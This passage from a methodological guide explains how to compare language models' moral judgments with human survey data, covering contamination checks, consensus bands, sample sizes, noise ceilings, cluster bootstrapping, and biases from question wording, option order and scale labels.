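Not all of this is evidence of memory, because a model that had never seen a questionnaire could still work out that an item about being reserved measures extraversion. When Han and colleagues asked models for an item by its number, the average model's answer was no closer to the real wording than a generic description of the trait would be. GPT-5 came considerably closer, which suggests it had learned much of the text.

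For most commercial models, outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so they use indirect checks.

**Release dates.** Researchers can choose stories that first appeared after the model's training cutoff, when its data is supposed to end. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) applied this check to GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023. The model predicted the results of papers from 2024 more accurately than those from any other year, which is some evidence against memorisation. But a paper from 2024 may have circulated as a draft a year earlier, so researchers need to know when the material first became public.

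Stated cutoffs are also unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024. A cutoff stated too late only makes researchers too cautious, but one stated too early can let in scenarios that the model has already seen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff, for instance because its developers used later user feedback in training. A dataset can also pass the cutoff check for current models and fail it for later ones. The forum posts from 2024 came after the cutoff of the GPT models that Russo and colleagues tested, but a model trained in 2026 may well have seen them.

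A newly written story that has never been online cannot be in the training data word for word, but a very similar one can. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the public training data of an Olmo 3 model for items from existing benchmarks. For MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, the search found no exact copies or items equivalent in meaning. For one set of logic puzzles, it found many exact copies and a few equivalents. A new moral dilemma may likewise be the trolley problem with a different vehicle, and a model that has learned the usual answer can apply it.

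**Altered items.** A model that has memorised a famous story may answer differently when the surface details change. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) recast the trolley problem as an air crash and found that most models answered inconsistently with the classic wording. But many also answered inconsistently across two versions of the original, judging it permissible to divert the trolley and then declining to divert it, or the reverse, so memorisation is only one possible explanation. People may also judge the air crash differently, so the altered story needs its own human answers, especially since Schröder and colleagues found that small changes in wording can shift human ratings.

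Russo and colleagues used both dates and rewriting. GPT-4o-mini retold each forum post without the forum's jargon, and the researchers then asked it three times whether the new text seemed to come from that forum. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never identified. This removes an obvious cue, but a model may have learned from a story even if it doesn't recognise where the story came from. The filter also relied on one model, although the researchers tested ten, and the few posts that passed may differ from the rest. People had judged the original posts while the models judged the retellings, so some of the measured disagreement may come from what the retellings left out.

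When the training data is public, researchers can search it directly. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) breaks a test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and calculates the share that appears in the data. Items below 20% count as clean, and items at 80% or above count as dirty. A paraphrase can pass this test and still raise a model's score, according to work that *Excess Separability* (2026) cites, so a clean result doesn't prove that a story is new to the model. A dirty result also doesn't prove that the model relied on memory. Researchers can still learn from reporting results for old and new stories separately, provided that the two sets are similar in difficulty and in how much people agree about them.

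### Clear cases and contested ones

Suppose a model sides with the majority on every clear case and on half of the contested ones. It will agree with the majority 95% of the time on a test with 90 clear cases and 10 contested ones, but only 75% of the time on a test with 50 of each.

Existing datasets differ greatly in how much people agree on their items. ETHICS excludes items with low agreement. In MoCa, 75 of the 206 stories, including nearly half of the moral ones, are ambiguous, meaning that between 40% and 60% of people answered yes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, deliberately started from 680 highly ambiguous dilemmas. They compared models with people on 20 scenarios, sorting each set of answers into "break the rule", "keep the rule" or "ambiguous". GPT-4o Mini matched the human category on 65% of the scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5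 on 50%. The tests are too different for these figures to be judged poor beside a score on ETHICS.

It is also unclear what agreement should mean on contested stories. If 52% of people say that an act was permissible, a model that says no agrees with almost half of them. Comparing the shares of yes answers avoids treating either answer as correct, but it can penalise a model for answering consistently. A model that always gives the majority's answer will be 5 points from the human share when 95% of people agree, and 45 points away when 55% do. This probably explains part of the gap that Russo and colleagues found between people and the GPT models they tested. The gap averaged 25 points overall and 34 points on the most contested dilemmas, where even the best models often kept to one answer.

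A story may also divide people because it is badly written. If half the readers think someone else would have renovated Noor's park, they disagree with the other half about the facts. Researchers can detect this by asking participants what they took to be true in the story. They should fix or drop such stories before counting divided answers as moral disagreement.

To sort stories by consensus, take the share of people who answer yes, *p*, and use the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. This gives 0.5 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. A sound procedure would be:

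1. Ask a pilot group of people about the exact text that the model will receive.
2. Assign each story to a consensus band, such as 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.9 to 1, with limits fixed before anyone runs the model.
3. Select enough stories from each band to support the intended claim.
4. Collect new human answers to the selected stories, and compare the model with those.
5. Report the results for each band separately.

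Step 4 needs new answers because some stories fall in a band by chance. Nie and colleagues collected 25 answers per story, and with that many, a story that divides people evenly would still have about a 23% chance of falling outside the ambiguous band. Fixing the limits in advance prevents researchers from moving them later to make a model look better.

For ratings on a scale, consensus means that individual ratings cluster tightly around their average. This differs from severity, since people may agree closely that an act is only slightly wrong. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, sorted published vignettes into six bands by how severe people had rated them, then asked five models which of two violations was worse. They presented each band in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. Only 36 of these sets fitted a single ranking of moral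 values. When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models seemed to have a clear ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the rankings found in the separate sets.

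## Choosing the human sample and its size

The people who judge the stories determine which population the results describe, and a larger sample lets researchers detect smaller differences between people's judgments and the model's. Extra answers cannot make up for asking the wrong people, so the choice of participants comes first.

### Crowdworkers, random samples and experts

Many studies recruit crowdworkers through online platforms. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 727 people this way for *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, matching the sample to the US population on ethnicity, gender and age. Matching gives a sample about the right number of women over 60, for example, but those who take paid surveys may think differently from those who don't.

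A probability sample reduces this problem by drawing people at random from the whole adult population, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. The same paper uses the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which requires such samples in every country, with a target of 1,400 people in each. Its rules forbid interviewers to replace someone who refuses with someone easier to reach. Refusals can still distort the results, but much less than letting people volunteer does.

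Surveys of this quality are expensive, so researchers who study language models usually have to use questions from existing ones. The ISSP module that Dillion and colleagues used, for example, covers family life and gender roles and contains no vignettes. Researchers therefore often have to choose between testing their own stories on a convenience sample and using someone else's questions with a good sample.

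Using experts as the human sample changes what the comparison can show. If a model's judgments match those of moral philosophers, it agrees with people who have thought about the subject for years, but this is little evidence that it agrees with the public. It is also not obvious that experts set a higher standard, since the raters in Kilov and colleagues' experiments did not prefer philosophers' answers to those of lay people.

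Small panels of careful annotators are more useful for checking the stories themselves. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model labeled 229 acts on a five-level scale from extreme wrong to extreme virtue, and three people then labeled the same acts without seeing the model's labels. The median human label matched the model's on 207 acts and was within one level on 228. The three people's Krippendorff's alpha was 0.948, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Because they agreed so closely, three people were enough for this check, but they were too few to show what share of the public approves of an act.

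### Comparing countries

The "human" average in these studies is often American. To see how models do elsewhere, Dillion and colleagues took 36 ISSP questions with fixed answer options and asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B to estimate the average answer in each of 32 countries. The survey data came out in August 2025, after both models' training cutoffs. The errors below are mean squared errors, the average squared difference between the model's estimate and the actual mean.

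| Model | Correlation across countries and questions | Mean squared error | Closest countries | Furthest countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .60 | 0.43 | United States (0.25), Italy (0.26), Hungary (0.30) | Japan (0.84), Greece (0.81), France (0.63) |
| Llama 3.3 | .50 | 0.34 | India (0.15), South Africa (0.16), United States (0.22) | Japan (0.64), Slovenia (0.53), Finland (0.50) |

A squared error of 0.84 means that GPT-4.1 typically missed Japan's averages by about 0.9 points, which is a lot on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 5 ("strongly disagree"). Both models did well on the United States and worst on Japan. But France was among the worst countries for both models and India was the best for Llama, so Western bias alone does not explain the pattern.

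The correlation of .60 does not by itself show that the model can predict national differences. Some statements about family life are more popular than others almost everywhere, so a model that gave the same answers for all 32 countries could still achieve a respectable correlation. GPT-4.1's correlation with the pooled international averages was higher, at .68. A better test would subtract each question's international average from the predicted and actual answers, then correlate what remains.

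A model can also predict a country's average answer well but individual citizens' answers badly. When Dillion and colleagues gave Llama the demographic details of individual respondents and asked it to predict their answers, India had the largest error of the 32 countries. Part of that error reflects disagreement among Indians, which a model doesn't need to capture to predict the average.

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer divide between Western and non-Western countries. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), 90,802 people in 48 countries rated statements from 1 to 5 on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer, repeating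 each question ten times, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini Pro.

For each country, they combined each model's errors on the six concerns into a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the six squared errors. A model that was 0.3 points off on every concern would have a distance of about 0.73. The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated moral concern in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They also tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. OpenAI has since replaced all three GPT models, so the size of these errors is now mainly of historical interest.

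Some of the error may come from the human data. The participants answered online and may have been better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than others in their country. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's age and sex distribution, but this would not correct for education. The samples averaged about 1,900 participants per country, so chance has little effect on the national means, but recruiting another 1,900 people the same way would probably reproduce the same bias.

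Scores from different countries are also comparable only if the questionnaire measures the same thing in each. According to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of such instruments, a study of 27 countries did not support the five-part structure of the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire. A newer version with the six concerns above performed better in 19 countries. Even with a sound questionnaire, people in one country may use the top of a rating scale more readily than people in another. A model that estimated their values correctly but did not account for this habit would seem to underestimate their moral concern.

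The researchers surveyed 4,666 more people in nine countries in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated non-Western populations. The researchers also repeated the comparison with a questionnaire based on a different theory of morality, using data from 63 countries, and the models' estimates for non-Western populations were again far off. Translation and the choice of theory are therefore unlikely to explain the result, although neither check rules out differences in how people use rating scales.

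### First and second languages

International samples often include people who answer in a language they learned at school. This can affect their moral judgments, because people tend to accept harm for a better outcome more readily when they read a dilemma in a foreign language (the foreign language effect). One explanation is that a second language carries less emotional weight. Another is that it makes people read more slowly and think harder.

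*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) reuses the answers of 1,675 Iranian bilinguals, most of them Muslim, to compare people with ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 12 scenarios. Some had answered in Persian, their first language, and others in a second language, mainly English. The table shows the share who rejected an act, either by answering no or by giving it the lowest of seven moral ratings.

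| Act | Persian | English |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a stranger off a footbridge to save five people | 63% | 65% |
| Keeping money from a lost wallet | 86% | 82% |
| Lying on a résumé | 78% | 81% |
| Lunching with a judge to win a case | 65% | 52% |
| Torturing a kidnapper to find abducted children | 32.5% | 23.5% |
| Taking a comatose patient's organs to save five people | 31.4% | 18% |

Both models refused the first four acts and rated the last two at 1 or 2 out of 7. On the lunch with the judge, their answers clearly matched those of most Persian readers, but it is uncertain whether they also matched those of most English readers. The study behind that scenario had 610 participants, and even if half of them had read it in English, chance alone could easily turn an even split into 52%.

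The language difference was largest in the judge, torture and organ scenarios, and small in the wallet and résumé scenarios. It reversed in a hospital scenario, where Persian readers were more willing to take their own son off a ventilator to save five patients. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction for second-language readers. They need to record which language each person used and, where the sample is large enough, report the groups separately.

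The sample also differs from the usual American one in nationality and religion. Any of these differences could cause a gap between these participants and the models, so it would be wrong to describe such a gap simply as one between people and machines.

### How many answers each story needs

Suppose a share *p* of the population would answer yes to a question about a story, and *n* people chosen at random answer it. The share of yeses in the sample will typically differ from *p* by about one standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 25 people and an even split, this is √(0.25/25) = 0.10, or ten percentage points. For 100 people it is five points, because halving the error takes four times as many people.

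An error of ten points matters when researchers sort stories by consensus. With MoCa's 25 answers per story, a story counts as ambiguous if 10 to 15 people (40% to 60%) answer yes. The chance of exactly *k* yes answers is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where *p* is the chance that any one person answers yes and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. For an evenly split story, *p* is 0.5 and the chances of 10 to 15 yes answers add up to 0.77, so researchers have a 23% chance of mistaking the story for a clear case.

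Clear cases can also look ambiguous:

| True share of yes | The sample misleads if it shows | Chance with 25 answers | Chance with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Under 40% or over 60% | 23% | 3.5% |
| 65% | 60% or less | 37% | 17% |
| 70% | 60% or less | 19% | 2% |

Even 100 answers are not enough to classify every story near the edge of the band. Researchers can accept some errors there, collect more answers to borderline stories, or report each story's share with its uncertainty instead of a label.

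Sampling error also means that even a model that always gave the population's majority answer would sometimes disagree with the majority in the sample. If 60% of the population would answer yes to a story, there is about a 15% chance that most of a 25-person sample will answer no.

Studies of how people respond to a feature need even more participants, because each version of the story has its own sampling error. In the invented merry-go-round result, 80% of readers said yes to one version and 50% to the other. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. With 25 readers per version, it is about 13 points, so the 95% interval for the 30-point effect runs from about 5 to 55 points. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies.) A model whose answers shifted by either 10 or 50 points would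 be consistent with that result. With 100 readers per version, the interval narrows to about 17 to 43 points.

The standard error of an average rating is the standard deviation of the individual ratings divided by √*n*. In Dillion and colleagues' US data, individual ratings of a scenario had an average standard deviation of about 1.35 on a scale from −4 to 4, so the average of 25 such ratings would have a standard error of 0.27 points. An error of that size matters little when comparing a theft with a kindness, but it could hide the difference between two similar thefts.

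### Reliability and the noise ceiling

Because human averages contain random error, even a model that gave the exact population average for every story would not match them perfectly. The best score such a model could expect is the noise ceiling. Researchers can estimate it from the human data alone:

1. Divide the participants at random into two halves.
2. Calculate each story's average in each half, and correlate the two sets of averages.
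3. Repeat this with many random divisions, and take the mean correlation, *r*. This is the split-half reliability.
4. Estimate the reliability of the full sample as *R* = 2*r*/(1 + *r*), known as the Spearman–Brown formula.
5. Take the square root of *R*. This is the highest correlation that a perfect model could expect.

If the halves correlate at .80, the full sample's reliability is 1.6/1.8, or .89, and the ceiling is √.89, or about .94.

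An example shows where the formulas come from. Suppose the true averages vary across stories with a variance of 4, and sampling error adds a variance of 1 to each half's averages. The two halves share only the true averages, so they correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = .80. The full sample has twice as many people, which cuts the error variance to 0.5 and raises the reliability to 4/4.5 = .89. A perfect model's answers equal the true averages, with no error, so they correlate with the full sample's averages at the square root of this reliability, or .94.

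A model that correlates with people at .85 should therefore be compared with .94 rather than 1. Dividing .85 by .94 gives .90, an estimate of how well the model would correlate with human averages that contained no error. Researchers should also report the uncorrected correlation, because a poor estimate of reliability can make the corrected one too high, even above 1.

The ceiling depends on the stories as well as the number of people. If every story in a set is contested, with true shares of yes spread evenly between 40% and 60%, the true differences between stories are smaller than the sampling error of 25 answers. The reliability is about .25, so the expected correlation for a perfect model is only about .50. With 100 answers per story, the ceiling rises to about .76. Without this calculation, a model that scores .45 on the set would look poor, even though with 25 answers per story that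 score is close to the ceiling.

When error is measured in scale points, the ceiling becomes a floor. Dillion and colleagues divided their US participants into random halves 1,000 times and found that the two halves' averages for a scenario differed by 0.23 points on average. A perfect model would miss the full sample's averages by about half as much, roughly 0.12 points, because the full sample has half the error variance of each half and a perfect model's predictions add no error.

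This floor makes it pointless to test whether a model's average absolute error is greater than zero. Absolute errors cannot be negative, so random errors above and below the true value cannot cancel out. All four models that Dillion and colleagues tested on these scenarios (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B) had errors significantly above zero, but so did one half of the participants when compared with the other half, in all 1,000 divisions.

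A significant result of this kind does not by itself show meaningful misalignment, as Dillion and colleagues conclude, but sampling error explains very little of the models' mismatch in their data. If sampling errors are roughly bell-shaped, a perfect model would have a mean squared error of about 0.02. Qwen-3-32B, the closest of the four models, had 0.57, which means a typical miss of about 0.75 scale points. GPT-5 had 1.00.

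### Stories are a sample too

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a kind of judgment, such as judgments of everyday wrongs, rather than about the particular stories they used. The stories are then also a sample, and adding participants does not enlarge that sample.

Suppose a model's ratings correlate with human averages at .61 over 30 stories. Researchers can find a 95% interval using Fisher's transformation, *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which puts correlations on a scale where their sampling error is roughly bell-shaped. In this example, *z* is 0.709. Its standard error is 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of stories, which gives 1/√27, or 0.192. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.332 and 1.086, which convert back to correlations of about .32 and .80. The result is compatible with both a fairly weak match and a strong one. With the same correlation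 and number of stories, the interval would be just as wide if 50,000 people had rated each story instead of 50.

Researchers with a fixed budget must therefore choose between more stories and more ratings per story. With 3,000 ratings, they could collect 100 on each of 30 stories or 25 on each of 120. If the stories range from kind acts to serious crimes, the larger set is the better choice, because 25 ratings per story are enough for high reliability and the additional stories narrow the interval around .61 to about .48 to .71. But if the researchers need to know which side the majority takes on each story, or if the stories are all contested, they should use fewer stories and ask more people about each.

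Confusing the two kinds of sample size can make a result look much more precise than it is. In the ISSP comparison, Dillion and colleagues estimated how much the actual average rises when GPT-4.1's prediction rises by one point. Using all 1,151 combinations of country and question, they got 0.49, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.52. Using the 36 international averages, they got 0.48, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.66. The first interval is narrower because that analysis counts the same 36 questions, repeated across countries, as over a thousand separate items. The second is more realistic for conclusions about family values in general.

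The country rankings are also imprecise because each country's correlation rests on at most 36 questions. GPT-4.1's correlation was .32 for Greece, with a confidence interval from about zero to .59, and .69 for the United States, with an interval from .47 to .83. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, although comparing the two countries question by question would be more precise because both answered the same questions.

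These intervals also assume that the stories resemble a random sample of the kind the researcher is studying, which they rarely do. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* has plenty of participants but only 12 scenarios, several of them about hospitals, so no formula can extend its results to judgments about promises or gossip.

### Several answers from one person

Participants usually judge more than one story, since it is easy to ask them another question. But a second answer from the same person gives less information than an answer from someone new, because a person who is unusually harsh about one story will often be harsh about the next.

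Zhang and colleagues asked people and models which of two people was morally better, describing each person by two acts. In their second human study, 25 participants each answered 40 such comparisons. The researchers analyzed ten of these, chosen in advance, giving 250 choices.

In five of the ten comparisons, one person's acts were much better overall, for instance two heroic acts against two small kindnesses. People picked the same person as the models in 114 of 125 choices, or 91%. In the other five, one person had an extreme virtue and a minor wrong, the other had two minor virtues, and the models' ratings of the separate acts added up to nearly the same total for both people. All ten models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, favoured the person with the extreme virtue in all five. People agreed with the models in 78 of 125 choices, or 62.4%.

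If those 125 choices were independent, the standard error would be √(0.624 × 0.376/125), or 4.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from about 54% to 71%. That would be decent evidence that people share the models' preference. But each participant made five of the choices, and someone who admires heroism enough to overlook a lie may do so every time. If every participant gave the same answer all five times, the study would have only 25 independent observations.

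Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling participants instead of choices, a method known as a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 25 participants at random from the original 25, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers of each participant drawn.
3. Calculate the share of choices that agree with the models.
4. Repeat this many times (they did so 100,000 times), and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the shares.

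Each draw keeps a person's five answers together, so a draw that happens to include several admirers of heroism moves the result by five choices for each of them. The resulting interval, 48.8% to 76.0%, includes 50%, so the study does not show that people lean either way on these comparisons.

The wider interval is about 1.6 times as wide as the one that assumes independence, so the 125 choices contain about as much information as 125/1.6², or 49, independent ones. The usual formula for this reduction is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per person and *ρ* is the correlation between answers from the same person. Here *m* is 5 and the reduction is a factor of about 2.6, so *ρ* is about 0.4.

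The same dependence also weakens the study's finding that a majority of participants sided with the models on all ten comparisons. On each of the five difficult ones, between 14 and 18 of the 25 participants agreed with the models. If the population were evenly split and a new group had judged each comparison, all five majorities would have favoured the models' choice about 3% of the time. Because the same 25 people judged all five, a few unusual participants could tip several majorities at once, which makes five chance majorities for the models more likely than 3%.

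Resampling participants keeps the same ten comparisons in every draw, so it does not show how the results would differ with other comparisons. To generalise to new people and new stories, researchers have to account for variation in both. They can resample both, or fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates separately how much answers vary between people and between stories. With only five stories of a kind, neither method can estimate the variation between stories well.

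The same reasoning applies to a model's repeated answers. Zewail and colleagues collected 103,680 responses from OpenAI's models, partly by asking each question ten times. Repeating the questions gives a more precise estimate of how a model answers them on average, but it adds no new countries, questions or models.

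## Choosing the question and response format

A model may judge the same story differently when researchers change only how they ask for a judgment. Researchers therefore need to choose a response format (the form in which they request an answer) and test how much the model's judgment depends on it.

### Five ways to record a judgment

Not every format works with closed models, which outsiders can use but not inspect.

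| Format | What it assumes | Possible with closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no", rescaled to add up to one | The next word is the verdict, and other words have little probability | Only if the company provides the probabilities |
| A one-word answer in chat | The word expresses a verdict, not a habit of using that word | Yes |
| A rating on a scale | The model uses the numbers and end labels as people do | Yes |
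| A choice between two described options | The order and labels of the options make no difference | Yes |
| Free text, coded afterwards | The text contains a decision, and the coder reads it correctly | Yes |

The probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no" are easy to collect, but rescaling them to sum to 1 can hide how unlikely both answers were. If a model assigns 0.02 to "yes", 0.01 to "no" and the remaining 0.97 to phrases such as "It depends", the rescaled figure is 67% yes, based on only 3% of the model's probability. Researchers should report the total for the two words as well as the ratio between them.

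Free text avoids answer words and labels, but someone has to decide what each response means. Huang (2026) tested this method in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, as part of a study of ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas. The models wrote what they would do, and two other models coded the responses. Both coders found a decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and they never assigned the same response to opposite sides. This worked well because the prompt asked for a single course of action. An open request for thoughts would presumably yield more uncodable responses.

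Scores from different formats should not be compared, because they measure different things. Suppose a model is certain that an act is just barely acceptable. It might rate the act 55 out of 100 every time and also answer "yes" every time, so its score is 55 in one format and 100 in the other. So a model whose ratings differ from people's by 10 points is not necessarily closer to them than a model whose share of yes answers differs by 20 points. In Huang's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings were close to the average of all the models tested, but its yes/no answers without reasoning were the most distorted of all.

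### Reversing the question

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 both when asked whether a person should act and when asked whether the person should refrain. A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model's judgment is against acting, and one who asked only the second would conclude the opposite.

If exactly one of the two courses can be right, coherent answers add up to 1, but these two answers of 0.3 add up to 0.6. The 0.3 for refraining implies that support for acting is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. Averaging this with the 0.3 for acting gives 0.5, so the apparent verdict came from the format. In general, if *a* is the probability of yes to acting and *r* the probability of yes to refraining, support for acting is (*a* + 1 − *r*)/2 and the lean towards "yes" is (*a* + *r* − 1)/2. A model that answered 0.1 and 0.5 would have the same lean as this one, −0.2,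 but its support for acting would be 0.3, so it would still oppose acting after the correction.

The correction assumes that the lean is equally strong in both directions and that the questions are true opposites. Questions that use "should" can violate the second assumption, since someone who thinks either course is permissible may sensibly deny both that the person should act and that the person should refrain. "Which of the two would you do?" avoids this problem because it asks for a choice between them.

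Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found this kind of incoherence in GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Their first study compared the models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 dilemmas. According to Dolan, 13 were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, and nine were collective action problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as saving water in a drought.

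The models were more altruistic than people on the collective action problems. On the moral dilemmas they had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. These tendencies can combine. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps others. Across both cases, the models chose altruism about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for people. A study that asked only one kind of question would have found either no difference between models and people or a difference of about 49 percentage points.

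The second study, with 474 new participants, confirmed the omission bias and reversed the wording of the questions. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice changed with the wording even when the choice was the same. The third study, with 491 participants, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. Reversing the question in these dilemmas produced an average gap of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models, according to 404 Media.

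The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. Dolan reports that the chat version had both biases, while the version without further training and Centaur, which was trained on psychology experiments, did not. Since Centaur had also received further training, the likely cause is training for chat in particular. But this conclusion is based on one family of models, and companies have since changed their training methods.

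Doing nothing and saying "no" are easy to confuse. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, describe a driver who has hit a deer, leaving it in agony, and whose friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version the friend waits for instructions, and in the other she will go ahead unless the driver stops her. The researchers ask "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" in one and "Will you stop your friend?" in the other, and count two noes as omission bias. But a model that simply prefers the word "no" would give the same two answers. Two further questions, in which "yes" means doing nothing, would separate the explanations:

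| Situation and question | Model that prefers doing nothing | Model that prefers saying "no" | Model that wants the deer put down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend waits: will you tell her to go ahead? | No | No | Yes |
| Friend waits: will you leave the deer as it is? | Yes | No | No |
| Friend is about to act: will you stop her? | No | No | No |
| Friend is about to act: will you let her go ahead? | Yes | No | Yes |

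With this limitation, Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the problem persists in models newer than those of 2024. On 218 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave two noes 17.9% of the time, Grok 4.3 11.9% and GLM-4.6 25.2%. These rates are higher than an ordinary set of dilemmas would give, because the researchers kept scenarios on which a language model playing five kinds of moral philosopher reached opposite verdicts. The average for these three models, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-4o was 16.6% on the selected scenarios and 7.5% on a random set from the same pool.

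The lean towards "no" now varies more between models. Huang retested it, mostly on the dilemmas from the 2025 study, by changing "Do you approve?" to "Do you oppose?". If a model leans towards neither answer, its probabilities of saying "yes" to the two questions should add up to 1. With the options printed as "yes or no", the total for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning averaged only about 0.09, although some of its answers could not be scored. The total for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was very close to 1, and Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes". Neither Huang nor Lee and colleagues collected new human answers, so it is unknown whether the strongest current models still have more omission bias than people.

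A model that shows little bias on yes/no questions may still show one in another format. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no bias towards yes or no. When Huang replaced the words with letters, one meaning yes and the other no, the model clearly favoured whichever letter meant yes, even after he had balanced the letters and their order. The effect was 0.42 when he reversed the questions by changing only the verb, where 1 would mean that the model always chose the letter for yes. When he rewrote the whole question instead, the effect fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Researchers should therefore reverse their questions in at least two ways before attributing a bias to a model.

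The comparison used to detect a bias also matters. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports that five models leaned towards "no" on English legal questions, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. The counts don't really support this. If a model had no lean, its yes answers to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" would add up to about the number of items. GPT-4o answered yes to the first on 1,417 of 3,394 items and to the second on 1,918, a total of 98%. For the other four models the total was between 120% and 130%, which is a lean towards "yes". Braun compared how often each model answered no to "Do you disagree?" with how often it rejected the first option in a neutral question, but answering no to "Do you disagree?" means accepting that option.

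### The order and labels of options

A forced choice between two outcomes avoids any bias towards "yes" or "no", but a model may still favour an option because of its position or label. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and labelled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". The models broadly shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

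Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced the Llama 2 results almost exactly. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", many preferences reversed. They also found that the original method had distributed the characters unevenly between the labels, which can make a preference for a label look like a moral preference. Suppose a model picks Case 1 60% of the time regardless of what it says, and Case 1 spares the younger people in 70% of the scenarios. The model will spare the younger people in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%, of scenarios, even though age has no effect on its choices. When Oh and Demberg balanced the data, they found that some models chose at random on several features.

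These models are obsolete, but order still affects new ones. In Huang's yes/no questions, the two Gemini models favoured the option printed first, while the Claude models that showed a sizeable effect favoured the last. The same model could lean the opposite way when the labels changed, so no standard correction exists. Researchers should instead present every story in both orders and with each label attached to each option, then average the results. They should also report how often the model's choice changed, because an average of 50% can come from a model that picks each option about half the time in either order or from one that always picks the first.

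### Scale labels

Ratings also depend on how the question is asked. Huang used scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, reversed the scales, and varied whether the question was if an action was acceptable, was right or should be done. The models rated both the act and its alternative, and Huang took the difference as the model's position, from −1 to 1. A model's position on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across these forms. That is far less than the largest effects in the yes/no format, but it could change which of two similar acts ranks higher.

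The wording of the question accounted for about 45% of the variation between forms, the direction of the scale for about 20%, and the choice between 0–10 and 0–100 for only 2% to 3%. Researchers can check the effect of direction by swapping the end labels on a subset of stories, so that 0 means "totally acceptable", and converting the ratings back. If the converted ratings differ from the originals, researchers should use both directions throughout. Changing "acceptable" to "right" is riskier because it may change the judgment requested, and human participants would need the new question too.

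### Asking for reasons first

Reasoning before the answer can change the verdict, and so can the order of the steps. Lee and colleagues tested eight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, with several instructions:

| Instruction | No to both versions | Yes to both versions | Same outcome preferred in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
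| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the reversed situation, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

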